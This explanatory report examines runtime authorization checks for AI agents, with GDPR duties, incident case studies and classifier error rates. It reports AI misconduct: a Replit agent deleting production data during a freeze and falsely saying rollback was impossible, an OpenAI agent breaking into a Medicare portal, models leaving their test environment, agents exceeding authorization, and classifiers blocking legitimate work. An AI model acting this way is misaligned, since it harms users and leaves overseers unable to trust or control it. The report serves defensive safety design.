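The results for private data are the most relevant to customer records. Both private-data actions in the simulation were unnecessary, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting the assigned work. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". Of those 23, 17 later let the assistant read private messages. Including the two who chose "allow", the assistant read the messages of 19 of the 35 participants, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that was asked to approve each action.

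It is unclear why the group with rules approved more. Yan recruited extra participants for that group alone after random assignment, although an analysis without them gave a similar result. The participants were protecting imaginary data and faced no consequences. A firm's privacy officer might write stricter rules for real customers, but the firm should not count an "ask" rule as a restriction until it knows how often people refuse.

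### A correct rule with a wrong label

Rules about consequences depend on correct tool labels, such as the "disburse-value" label that brought store credits under the refund rule. Yan tested whether a model could supply such labels from each tool's name, description and input format. Three people independently labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases, and Yan compared the labels from four automatic methods with their consensus.

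| Method | Tools with every action label correct | Tools with the main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keyword matching | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Copying labels from the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| Broad read, write or admin permissions | 16.7% | 75.8% |

The 72.5 per cent is somewhat inflated, because it includes 20 tools that Yan had used to refine the model's instructions. The model matched the full set of labels for 69.0 per cent of the other 100.

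The difference between the two columns matters because a label can identify a tool's main action correctly and still be incomplete. For example, a tool might save a note to a customer's file and also email it to an outside courier. If the model labels the tool only as "create", a rule against sending customer data outside the firm does not apply, and the email goes out even though the rule is correct and the layer follows it exactly. The opposite mistake also occurs: if the model labels a tool that saves drafts as one that sends messages, the layer blocks work that would have disclosed nothing.

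When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the labels missed 14 per cent of the tools that the rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. These are shares of tools, not of actions, so one mislabelled tool that the agent uses all day could cause most of the harm. When the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, five received different action labels.

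Even perfect labels would not have prevented the shop's original problem, so the shop would still need its row limits. The model labels each tool once and does not examine individual calls, so a tool that looks up accounts has the same label whether the agent requests one account or 40,000.

### What the GDPR requires

If the shop serves customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes several of these design choices legal duties. A runtime check can help the shop meet them, but each duty leaves questions that the shop has to answer by other means.

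| Duty | What a check can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b): collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and do not use it in ways incompatible with them | Refuse a query that does not fit the declared task | Whether the original purpose was legitimate, and whether a new one is compatible with it |
| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c): use only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose | Limit fields and rows, and redact results | Which fields the task really needs, and whether the firm should hold the data at all |
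| Data protection by design and by default, Article 25: build suitable safeguards into the processing | Give the agent no access until a task requires it | The safeguards in the rest of the system, including how long it stores data |
| Automated decisions, Article 22: restrict solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Hold such a decision until a person has made it | Whether that person has real influence, and whether an exception applies |

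Refusing credit or an insurance claim could raise an Article 22 question, though looking up a parcel normally would not. The article permits solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on explicit consent. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. An authorization layer can route the case to an employee, but the decision would not be meaningfully human if the employee approved every recommendation without considering it.

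The layer's logs also hold personal data. A record of the agent's query may contain a customer's name or account number, and a record that includes the full result could copy all 40,000 accounts into a second system. Purpose limitation and data minimisation apply to that copy too. The shop can record the field names, the number of rows and a reference to the account instead of the contents, though a reference it can trace back to a customer is still personal data. The shop also has to decide who may read the log, for what purpose, and when to delete it.

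## Infrastructure changes and incident prevention

An infrastructure agent often proposes a command that gives little sign of its effects. For example, to delete a database table that looks unused, the agent may send a single line containing the table's name. Unlike a query for 40,000 accounts, that line contains no amount to compare with a limit. It also doesn't show that an online shop's checkout page reads the table every few seconds.

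### Why a command is hard to judge

A refund moves a stated sum to one card, but the length of an infrastructure command is unrelated to the size of its effect. A short command can rearrange every table in a database or remove all the servers a service runs on.

The text of a command can also mislead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the damage that coding agents do to files, gives the example of a request to run a project's setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex agent to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code in which the replacement was easy to miss among the error checks, and it included an option to stop asking about that editing command in future.

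Many products filter commands by comparing their text with a list of patterns. Three of the six coding products that Zhong and colleagues compared come with more than 100 such rules. The researchers still consider these filters unreliable, because different commands can have the same effect and one command can have different effects depending on the files around it.

Shared credentials make infrastructure changes riskier. Developers normally test changes on a development database, a copy that no customer uses. If the same credential also opens the production database, the same command may be harmless or disastrous depending on the database address in a settings file. The authorization layer has to determine which database the command will reach before it can apply any rule.

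### Limiting the effect

Separate credentials for development and production prevent many incidents without a check on each command. If the agent's credential works only on the development database and the agent deletes the wrong table, someone has to spend an hour rebuilding it. After a change is approved, a separate program with its own credential can apply it to production.

A dry run helps when a command's text does not show what the command will affect. The database can run the command on a recent copy and report which tables and rows changed. The authorization layer can then escalate any change that removes more than, say, 100 rows. But the dry run may not reveal that the checkout page depends on an affected table, because the checkout page does not use the copy.

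A deletion delay would reveal whether a table is still in use. When an agent deletes a table, the database renames it and keeps the contents for seven days. If the checkout page still uses the table, the page fails within minutes and an engineer restores the old name. The delay works less well for a table that only the month-end accounts use, since nobody may notice within a week that it is gone. The agent also must not be able to shorten the delay.

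Backups let the shop recover from errors discovered later, but restoring one loses any data entered since it was made. The shop should practise restoring the data to check that the backup is complete and to learn how long recovery takes. The agent's credential should not give access to the backups, because a single mistake could then destroy both the live data and the backups.

Limiting how much an agent can change at once reduces the damage a mistake does before it is discovered. An agent might apply a new configuration to one of 20 servers and wait before continuing. If traffic is evenly spread, a bad configuration affects about 5 per cent of requests at first.

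These controls also determine which actions need human approval. UT Austin suggests letting agents read files and edit their own working copies automatically, requiring approval of the exact action before a deployment, and requiring two people or an emergency procedure before an agent deletes data. A firm with a deletion delay and a tested backup could reasonably treat some deletions as reversible and reserve human review for the rest.

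Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that leaves the original files untouched until the user accepts an agent's changes. The agent works as if its changes had already taken effect, but it cannot accept them itself. After each command, YoloFS lists the files that actually changed so the agent can notice mistakes and undo them. Reading a secret key cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

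The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less often. These results are promising, but the test was small and run by the system's designers. They also apply only to files. A filesystem cannot hold back a command the agent has already sent to a cloud provider, which is how an infrastructure agent would usually remove a server.

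### Four questions about an incident

After an agent destroys something, it is easy to claim that a runtime check would have prevented it. Four questions help to test the claim:

1. Did the action pass through a point where a check could sit?
2. Could a rule written beforehand have described it?
3. Were the facts the rule needed available?
4. Would refusal have prevented the harm?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the claim fails. The question about rules is easy to answer too generously, because anyone can write a rule against an accident that has already happened. A rule that refused every deletion would have stopped many incidents, but few firms could work under it. A fair answer uses a rule that a sensible firm might have adopted in advance and kept. The question about refusal concerns events that never took place, so answering it requires judgement even when the facts are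 clear.

### Five cases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had repeatedly told the agent that a code freeze was in force, meaning it should change nothing. According to UT Austin, the agent then erased records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies from the production database. It also wrongly reported that the database could not be rolled back. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data, according to the engineer Vanlightly.

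Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The Stack quotes his announcement that Replit had started separating development and production databases automatically, with staging environments to follow. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also improved its rollback system and was developing a mode that lets the agent plan without touching live code.

The facts are more contested in the case of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes that caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to Reuters, the newspaper said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management service had gone down. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed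 on AI tools*.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The Financial Times text, posted on a forum under the heading *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

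In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

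Zhong and colleagues describe two cases in which users lost files. In one, a user of the coding product Cursor switched off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. In the other, an agent misplaced quotation marks in a command, which wiped an entire drive.

Those are the reported facts. The answers in the table are judgements based on them.

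| Case | Point for a check | Rule written beforehand | Facts available | Would refusal have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, at the production database | Yes: no production changes during a freeze | Only if the freeze was also a setting, since Lemkin declared it in chat | Almost certainly |
| AWS and Kiro | Yes, at the cloud account | Yes: a second person approves the deletion of a live environment | Probably | Probably, if the reported deletion caused the interruption |
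| Medicare portal | Possibly, at the agent's connection to the internet | Yes, as a list of permitted sites; much harder as a ban on misusing a site | The address, yes; the purpose of each request, less clearly | Yes for this portal, but the agent might have tried another |
| Cursor project | Yes, and protection already existed | Yes: cap the number of files deleted | Yes | Yes, if the user had left the protection on |
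| Wiped drive | Yes, at the filesystem | Yes: no deletions outside the project | Yes at the filesystem, but not reliably from the command's text | Almost certainly |

The Replit case is at least as strong an argument for separate credentials as for a runtime layer. If the agent had been unable to reach the production database, nobody would have needed a rule about freezes. Masad's main remedy was to separate the databases, and the backup saved Lemkin's data. The case also shows why a firm needs records that don't depend on what the agent reports, since the agent was wrong about whether recovery was possible.

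Amazon's explanation of the Kiro incident is compatible with the newspaper's. A misconfigured role can explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, which is a good reason to apply the check to people as well as agents. A runtime layer would not have helped if it had taken its permissions from the same misconfigured role. Asking the engineer who had given Kiro the job might not have helped either, because the engineer might have approved the deletion. According to *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, AWS later added mandatory reviews and training.

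In the Medicare case, the agent failed to get the data from one organization and then went on to another. An authorization layer that refused a single request and let the agent continue might have had the same result. Stopping the run and alerting a person would have been safer. A list of permitted sites would have been even more reliable, but it would have limited what the agent could research.

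OpenAI's Jason Kwon told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he said this enabled OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours. Notification in the Medicare case had taken almost three months. Faster notice limits further damage, but in New South Wales it came after the agent had gained access.

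The Medicare case also raises the question of who should be responsible for checking an agent's actions. OpenAI could check the agent's outgoing requests, but Services Australia, which suffered the breach, had no say in OpenAI's rules and could only protect its own portal.

The Cursor user switched off the protection because it prevented the agent from doing what he wanted. A narrower exception that let the agent delete only listed duplicates, and expired when it finished, would have allowed the clean-up and still protected the rest of the project.

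OpenAI reported that several of its models left their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and reached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checks on their assigned tools could no longer control what the models did there.

### What 290 reports have in common

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents misused their access to files. Most came from GitHub. They describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of possible attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

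Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, or 36 per cent. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking them, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. At least six reports involved both problems.

Limitations in the software around the model were a contributing factor in 218 reports. In 77 of them, restrictions on the product's own file tools did not apply to its general command line. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. Written instructions to the model were also unreliable. Models did not follow them in 38 reports, and in 28 the instructions had dropped out of the model's context when the software shortened a long conversation. A freeze on changes that is stated only in the conversation can fail in either way.

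Data was permanently lost in 40 per cent of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, with total loss in 23 per cent and partial loss in 17 per cent. Another 29 per cent took considerable effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to reverse. In 42 per cent of the cases, harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on, so a backup of that project alone would not have been enough.

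It would be a mistake to conclude from the 80 reports that automatic approval makes harm more likely, or to estimate by how much. That depends on how often people use it when nothing goes wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the 80 reports include every case with automatic approval. They make up 27.6 per cent of the total. If a tenth of all agent work ran with automatic approval, the rate of reports from that work would be

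(0.276 / 0.10) ÷ (0.724 / 0.90) ≈ 3.4

times the rate from other work. If half of all work ran that way, the ratio would be (0.276 / 0.50) ÷ (0.724 / 0.50), or about 0.4, and automatic approval would appear safer. The researchers had good reasons to judge that it contributed to these particular cases, but their collection does not include the ordinary sessions needed to choose between the two figures.

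The same problem affects comparisons between products. The collection has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but Claude Code may have had more users working on riskier tasks, or users who were more likely to report problems.

### Why incident lists give no prevention rate

A buyer of a runtime layer would like to know what share of harmful actions it prevents:

prevention rate = harmful actions stopped ÷ harmful actions that would otherwise have taken effect.

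An incident list contains mainly harmful actions that nobody stopped, so it doesn't show what share a firm's authorization layer blocked. If five harmful changes get through in a year, the list is the same whether the layer stopped half of the ten that agents proposed or 99 per cent of 500.

Near misses also go unreported. If an agent deletes a table and an engineer restores it before any customer notices, the firm has little reason to publish an account. Other incidents go unnoticed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. A company that never carried out such a review could have had a similar breach and have no record of it.

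Australia plans to make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. This should make public lists of incidents more complete, but it would not show how many harmful actions authorization checks had stopped.

The layer's log records refused actions, but a refusal does not prove that the action would have caused harm. The agent may have been right that the table was unused. Someone has to examine a sample of the refusals to find out. The firm also needs the number of safe actions to calculate how often the layer stops legitimate work.

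### A comparison that could measure prevention

A firm could begin by running the authorization layer for a month without enforcement, recording what it would have decided while the existing controls stayed in place. Engineers would then judge a random sample of the actions without knowing the layer's decisions. Comparing their judgments with those decisions would show how often the layer would have allowed harmful actions and how often it would have stopped legitimate ones. The comparison would not show what people and agents do after a refusal, which also affects how much harm the layer prevents.

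To measure that, the firm could introduce enforcement in stages. Suppose it has 40 engineering teams and adds the layer to eight of them each month, in an order drawn by lot. In each of the first four months, it compares the teams that have the layer with those still waiting. A new model or a busy season affects both groups, so it is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the layer than in a simple before-and-after comparison.

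It makes more sense to assign whole teams to work with or without the authorization layer than to assign individual actions, because the comparison should include the layer's effects on how agents and engineers behave. An agent that is refused one change may propose another a minute later, and engineers may become more or less careful once they know that a check is running.

During the trial, the firm should keep its other protections in place for every team, including separate credentials, deletion delays, tested backups and a ban on the most destructive actions. The trial then measures what the authorization layer adds to those controls, which the firm needs to know before it buys one.

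Harmful changes are rare, so the trial needs many actions. Suppose one action in 2,000 causes harm without the layer, and the firm wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction by half, using the usual 5 per cent significance level. If actions are independent and the two groups are equal in size, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ = 0.0005 is the rate without the layer, p₂ = 0.00025 is the rate with it, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. This gives roughly 94,000 actions in each group, with about 47 harmful changes expected without the layer and 24 with it. The real number would be higher, because actions by the same team tend to resemble one another and a staged rollout doesn't keep the groups equal.

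If the firm counted only disasters that occur once in 200,000 actions, it would need more than nine million actions in each group. It would do better to count smaller harms as well, such as changes that engineers had to reverse and data they had to restore. Those figures should come not from the layer's log but from outage reports and database records, which cover both groups in the same way. The firm should also record how long legitimate changes waited.

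Some teams will probably switch the authorization layer off when it gets in their way. The firm should still count them among the teams that have it, because the layer prevents less harm if engineers disable it under pressure.

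## Classifiers as authorizers and their error rates

A firm can write a rule against deleting more than 100 rows, but it can't list every command an infrastructure agent might write or every way a person might phrase a request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how someone at the company asked its coding agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Administrators need that role for other work, so choosing it was a mistake only because it didn't match the request, which was phrased in ordinary language.

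A written rule could stop the agent from ever granting the role, but a person would then have to handle every case in which someone needs it. A classifier can compare the sentence with the command, and in this case it blocked the command. It will also get some comparisons wrong, so a firm that relies on a classifier needs to know its error rate.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow the agent's proposed actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design and reports its error rates, which few vendors do.

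Routine operations such as reading files skip the classifier, as do actions covered by narrow permission rules the user has written. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because they would exempt the most damaging commands from the check.

The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March 2026 version. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. Without this information, the classifier cannot tell, for example, whether the agent looked up or made up the number of a job it proposes to cancel, if the user never mentioned that number.

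Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. A classifier that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far.

The classifier's instructions are fixed except for three parts that customers can edit: the systems they trust, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, the classifier treats "Can we fix this?" as a question that authorizes nothing, and it does not treat "clean up my branches" as permission to delete a batch of them.

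Each decision has up to two stages. In the first, the classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage gives it the same material and asks it to reason before making a final decision. The second stage can therefore clear an action that the first flagged, but it cannot catch one that the first missed.

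When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program brings in the user, or stops if no user is present. When the agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier checks the assignment before it goes out, because the second agent's classifier would otherwise treat it as the user's own instruction.

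### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 tool calls made during its employees' ordinary work. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Legitimate actions blocked, ordinary work | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
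|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms, which fell from roughly 850 to 40. It also cleared about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had correctly flagged, which raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

The 17 per cent is uncertain because the sample is small. If it represents nine misses out of 52, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic included only actions that an employee refused or a later review flagged, so the sample omits any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this sample to tune the first stage, so the classifier may do worse on new actions. The 1,000 synthetic cases give a more precise figure, but for a different and narrower problem.

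In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The request concerns the same code but does not mention overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

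*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) proposes a benchmark that isolates this kind of error. Each scenario keeps the request, policy and effect the same and changes only the evidence of permission, such as the scope of a grant, its issuer or whether someone has withdrawn it. A check that responds only to how dangerous an action looks will give the same answer every time and be wrong in half of the cases.

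### A test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on much harder material in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts for software operations work that made the user's goal clear but left the target, extent or risk of the change unclear. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each result with their own judgement of what the user had authorized.

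Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the unauthorized actions (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4), partly because 36.8 per cent of all the actions were changes that the classifier did not evaluate. Among the 160 actions it did evaluate, it missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the legitimate ones.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's, as Ji and colleagues point out, because the two tests used different kinds of work. A classifier's miss rate depends on the cases it is tested on. Suppose a classifier misses 5 per cent of clear violations and 80 per cent of ambiguous ones. It will miss 12.5 per cent overall if 90 per cent of the violations are clear, but 72.5 per cent if only 10 per cent are clear.

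The denominators also differ. The 81 per cent includes actions that never reached the classifier, so it measures the whole product on these tasks, while the 70.3 per cent comes closer to measuring the classifier itself. Ji and colleagues describe Anthropic's 17 per cent as a result on production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected actions, so neither test shows how often auto mode misses unauthorized actions in ordinary use.

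*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of the feature, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the classifier had too little information about the environment. The stress test suggests that this weakness can be large. A firm whose employees give agents short, vague instructions should expect more misses than one that uses detailed work orders.

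### Later results

Anthropic has changed the classifier since these tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company hired by Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

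Anthropic warns against treating the 7 per cent as a miss rate for real traffic. Its August post includes no new figure for real overeager actions, so the only published estimate is still the 17 per cent for a version that has since been replaced.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to block. Ten attempts at one scenario also provide less information than one attempt at each of ten scenarios. Treating only the 72 scenarios as independent, the method used in the earlier payment calculation gives an upper bound on the success rate of 3/72, or about 4 per cent.

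### One hundred unauthorized actions a day

Suppose a firm's agents propose 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them unauthorized, and a classifier performs at the March rates. It stops 83 of the unauthorized actions and misses 17. It also stops 0.4 per cent of the 99,900 legitimate actions, or about 400. Of the 483 actions it stops, 83 (17 per cent) are unauthorized.

More generally, if a share r of all actions is unauthorized, the classifier misses a share m of those, and it stops a share f of the legitimate ones, then the share of stopped actions that were really unauthorized is

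r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f].

This share depends heavily on r. If only ten of the 100,000 actions were unauthorized, the classifier would stop about eight of them along with the same 400 legitimate ones. Only 2 per cent of its stops would then be correct, even though its error rates would be the same.

In the same example, the second stage of auto mode reduces the number of legitimate actions stopped each day from about 8,500 to about 400, but increases the number of unauthorized actions let through from about seven to 17. That may be acceptable for a coding agent, which can usually try another approach when an action is blocked. A firm that uses a classifier only for supplier payments above 10,000 dollars might reasonably choose the stricter first stage alone.

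The assumed rate of one unauthorized action in 1,000 could be far from the actual rate, which few people have measured. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that coding agents with neutral instructions and no gate crossed a boundary in four of 60 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 16 per cent of runs. A run contains many actions, so the rate per action would be lower.

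Without a base rate, the number of blocked actions reveals little. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. But if a session sends 25 harmless actions to the classifier and each has a 0.4 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 10 per cent.

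False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure.

### Adding a second classifier

The firm might add a second classifier with the same 17 per cent miss rate and let either one block an action. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9 per cent of unauthorized actions, and about three a day get through instead of 17. If both make exactly the same mistakes, 17 still get through. Between these extremes,

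P(both miss) = m² + φm(1 − m),

where m is each classifier's miss rate and φ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With φ at 0.5, about 10 per cent get past both.

The second classifier can also add false alarms. If the two classifiers' false alarms are unrelated, together they stop about 800 legitimate actions a day, compared with 400 for one. Auto mode, by contrast, blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so its second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses.

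Two classifiers are likely to make the same mistake if they lack the same fact. If the user's request is vague, both may classify it as consent, even if different companies trained them. A second check is more promising if it uses different information. For a deletion, a classifier could read the conversation while ordinary software looks up who owns the files.

There is little direct evidence on how much such errors overlap. The models in Uchibeke's payment contest had different weaknesses, but they were choosing payments, not reviewing them. In Anthropic's comparison with human testers, the person and the classifier missed the same 110 of 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with about 100 expected if their errors were unrelated. The errors of two language models trained on similar text may overlap much more.

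### A classifier used outside its training

The trained classifier in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) performed well on one task and badly on another. It is part of an open-source system that first applies written rules to a proposed action. Those rules may then send the action to a pattern matcher and the classifier, either of which can block it. A separate language model judges harder cases, and a few go to a person.

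The classifier had learned to recognise prompt injections from about 16,000 labelled texts, and it was correct on 98.8 per cent of the texts set aside for testing. Fokou then applied it to agents' actions. In the strictest configuration, the system blocked all 280 harmful test actions but also 18 of 50 legitimate ones (36 per cent). The classifier caused 14 of those 18 errors. It labelled ordinary file changes, emails and web requests as injections with a reported confidence of 1.00, so its confidence score did not help identify the errors.

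The language model caused the other four. It received only the type and content of each action, without the user's request, and refused commands that it could not place in context. This resembles Anthropic's experience with a classifier that received only tool calls. Withholding the conversation prevents its contents from swaying the check, but also removes the evidence that the user asked for the action.

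In the default configuration, Fokou sent seven types of action to the language model instead of the trained classifier. The system blocked 277 of the 280 harmful actions and none of the 50 legitimate ones. These results are less impressive than they look, because he had added rules and patterns after earlier tests revealed gaps. With only 50 legitimate actions tested, the true false positive rate could also be as high as about 6 per cent.

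At a false positive rate of 36 per cent, the firm with 100,000 actions a day would stop almost 36,000 legitimate ones. A buyer should therefore ask what data a classifier was trained and tested on, because accuracy on emails or chat messages is weak evidence of accuracy on database changes.

### Two model judges and the labels behind a score

Uchibeke's payment study also tested how well language models recognise a completed payment. Its main results came from the record of executed tool calls, but two models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Grok 4.6, also classified the transcripts. Grok identified 99.1 per cent of the outcomes that the record confirmed. Mistral identified 64.4 per cent and missed 3,356.

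Those numbers imply about 9,400 confirmed outcomes, far more than the 140 forbidden transfers at the three restricted levels. Nearly all must come from the level that permitted any recipient and the one that permitted no payments. Mistral's result therefore mainly shows that a model can overlook a payment in a transcript, and it reveals less about how well a model judges whether a recipient was allowed. The judges reviewed the transcripts afterward and did not authorize any actions. Uchibeke also planned to compare their judgments with about 300 human labels but did not complete the comparison.

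The two judges often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.772 overall but only 0.167 at Level 3. Payments were extremely rare at that level, and a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when one outcome is rare. Even so, the low figure means that the choice of judge would have mattered.

A payment leaves a record that can settle such disagreements. There is often no equivalent record of whether a user authorized an action, so researchers have to rely on people or models to label the cases. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), Claude labeled 128 scenarios twice. The two passes agreed on every authorization label but on only 104 of the labels for harmful actions. A third pass decided the other 24, and a human reviewer other than the paper's author confirmed those decisions. The scenarios specified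 in advance which actions were permitted, which probably made authorization easier to label than it would be in a real conversation.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that a model judge and a human agreed on authorization 97 per cent of the time in a validation sample. In the case where they differed, the model treated surrounding information as part of the permission, while the person read the permission more narrowly. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes another borderline case, labelled "genuinely close", in which a user told an agent to implement a plan and the agent edited several files. The verdict was that the agent had stayed within its authority because the plan covered every edit, though one edit outside the plan would have reversed that verdict.

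These labels limit how precisely a test can measure error rates. If 3 per cent of the labels are debatable, a test cannot establish that a classifier with a 1 per cent error rate is better than one with 2 per cent. A classifier trained on such labels will also learn some of their mistakes.

### Why a score is not compliance

Suppose an insurer's classifier gives a 4,800-dollar payout a risk score of 0.03. The score does not identify the rule that permits the payout, the person who delegated the authority or the evidence that the policy requires. A claimant would also find it hard to contest a refusal based only on a score, because she would have no stated reason to rebut.

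A language model can generate a reason for its decision, as auto mode does when it blocks an action. The reason helps the agent find another approach and gives a reviewer somewhere to start. But the explanation is generated text, and an auditor can't assume it describes how the model reached its decision. With a written rule, the auditor can read the condition and check it against the stored facts.

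Decisions may also change when the firm has changed nothing. A customer that used auto mode before and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier could have received different decisions on the same action. Fokou warns that his language model's four mistaken refusals might not recur in a repeat test. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection for this reason.

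A classifier can match its labels perfectly and still enforce an unlawful policy. If an insurer has wrongly refused a certain kind of water damage claim for years, a classifier trained on its past decisions will learn to stop those payouts. Its measured accuracy will be high because those decisions also serve as the correct answers in the test. A written rule can be just as unlawful, but a lawyer can read it before the insurer applies it.

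### The case for classifiers

These are good reasons not to rely on a classifier alone, but the alternatives also make mistakes. In a test by Anthropic, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, while paid human testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the same commands.

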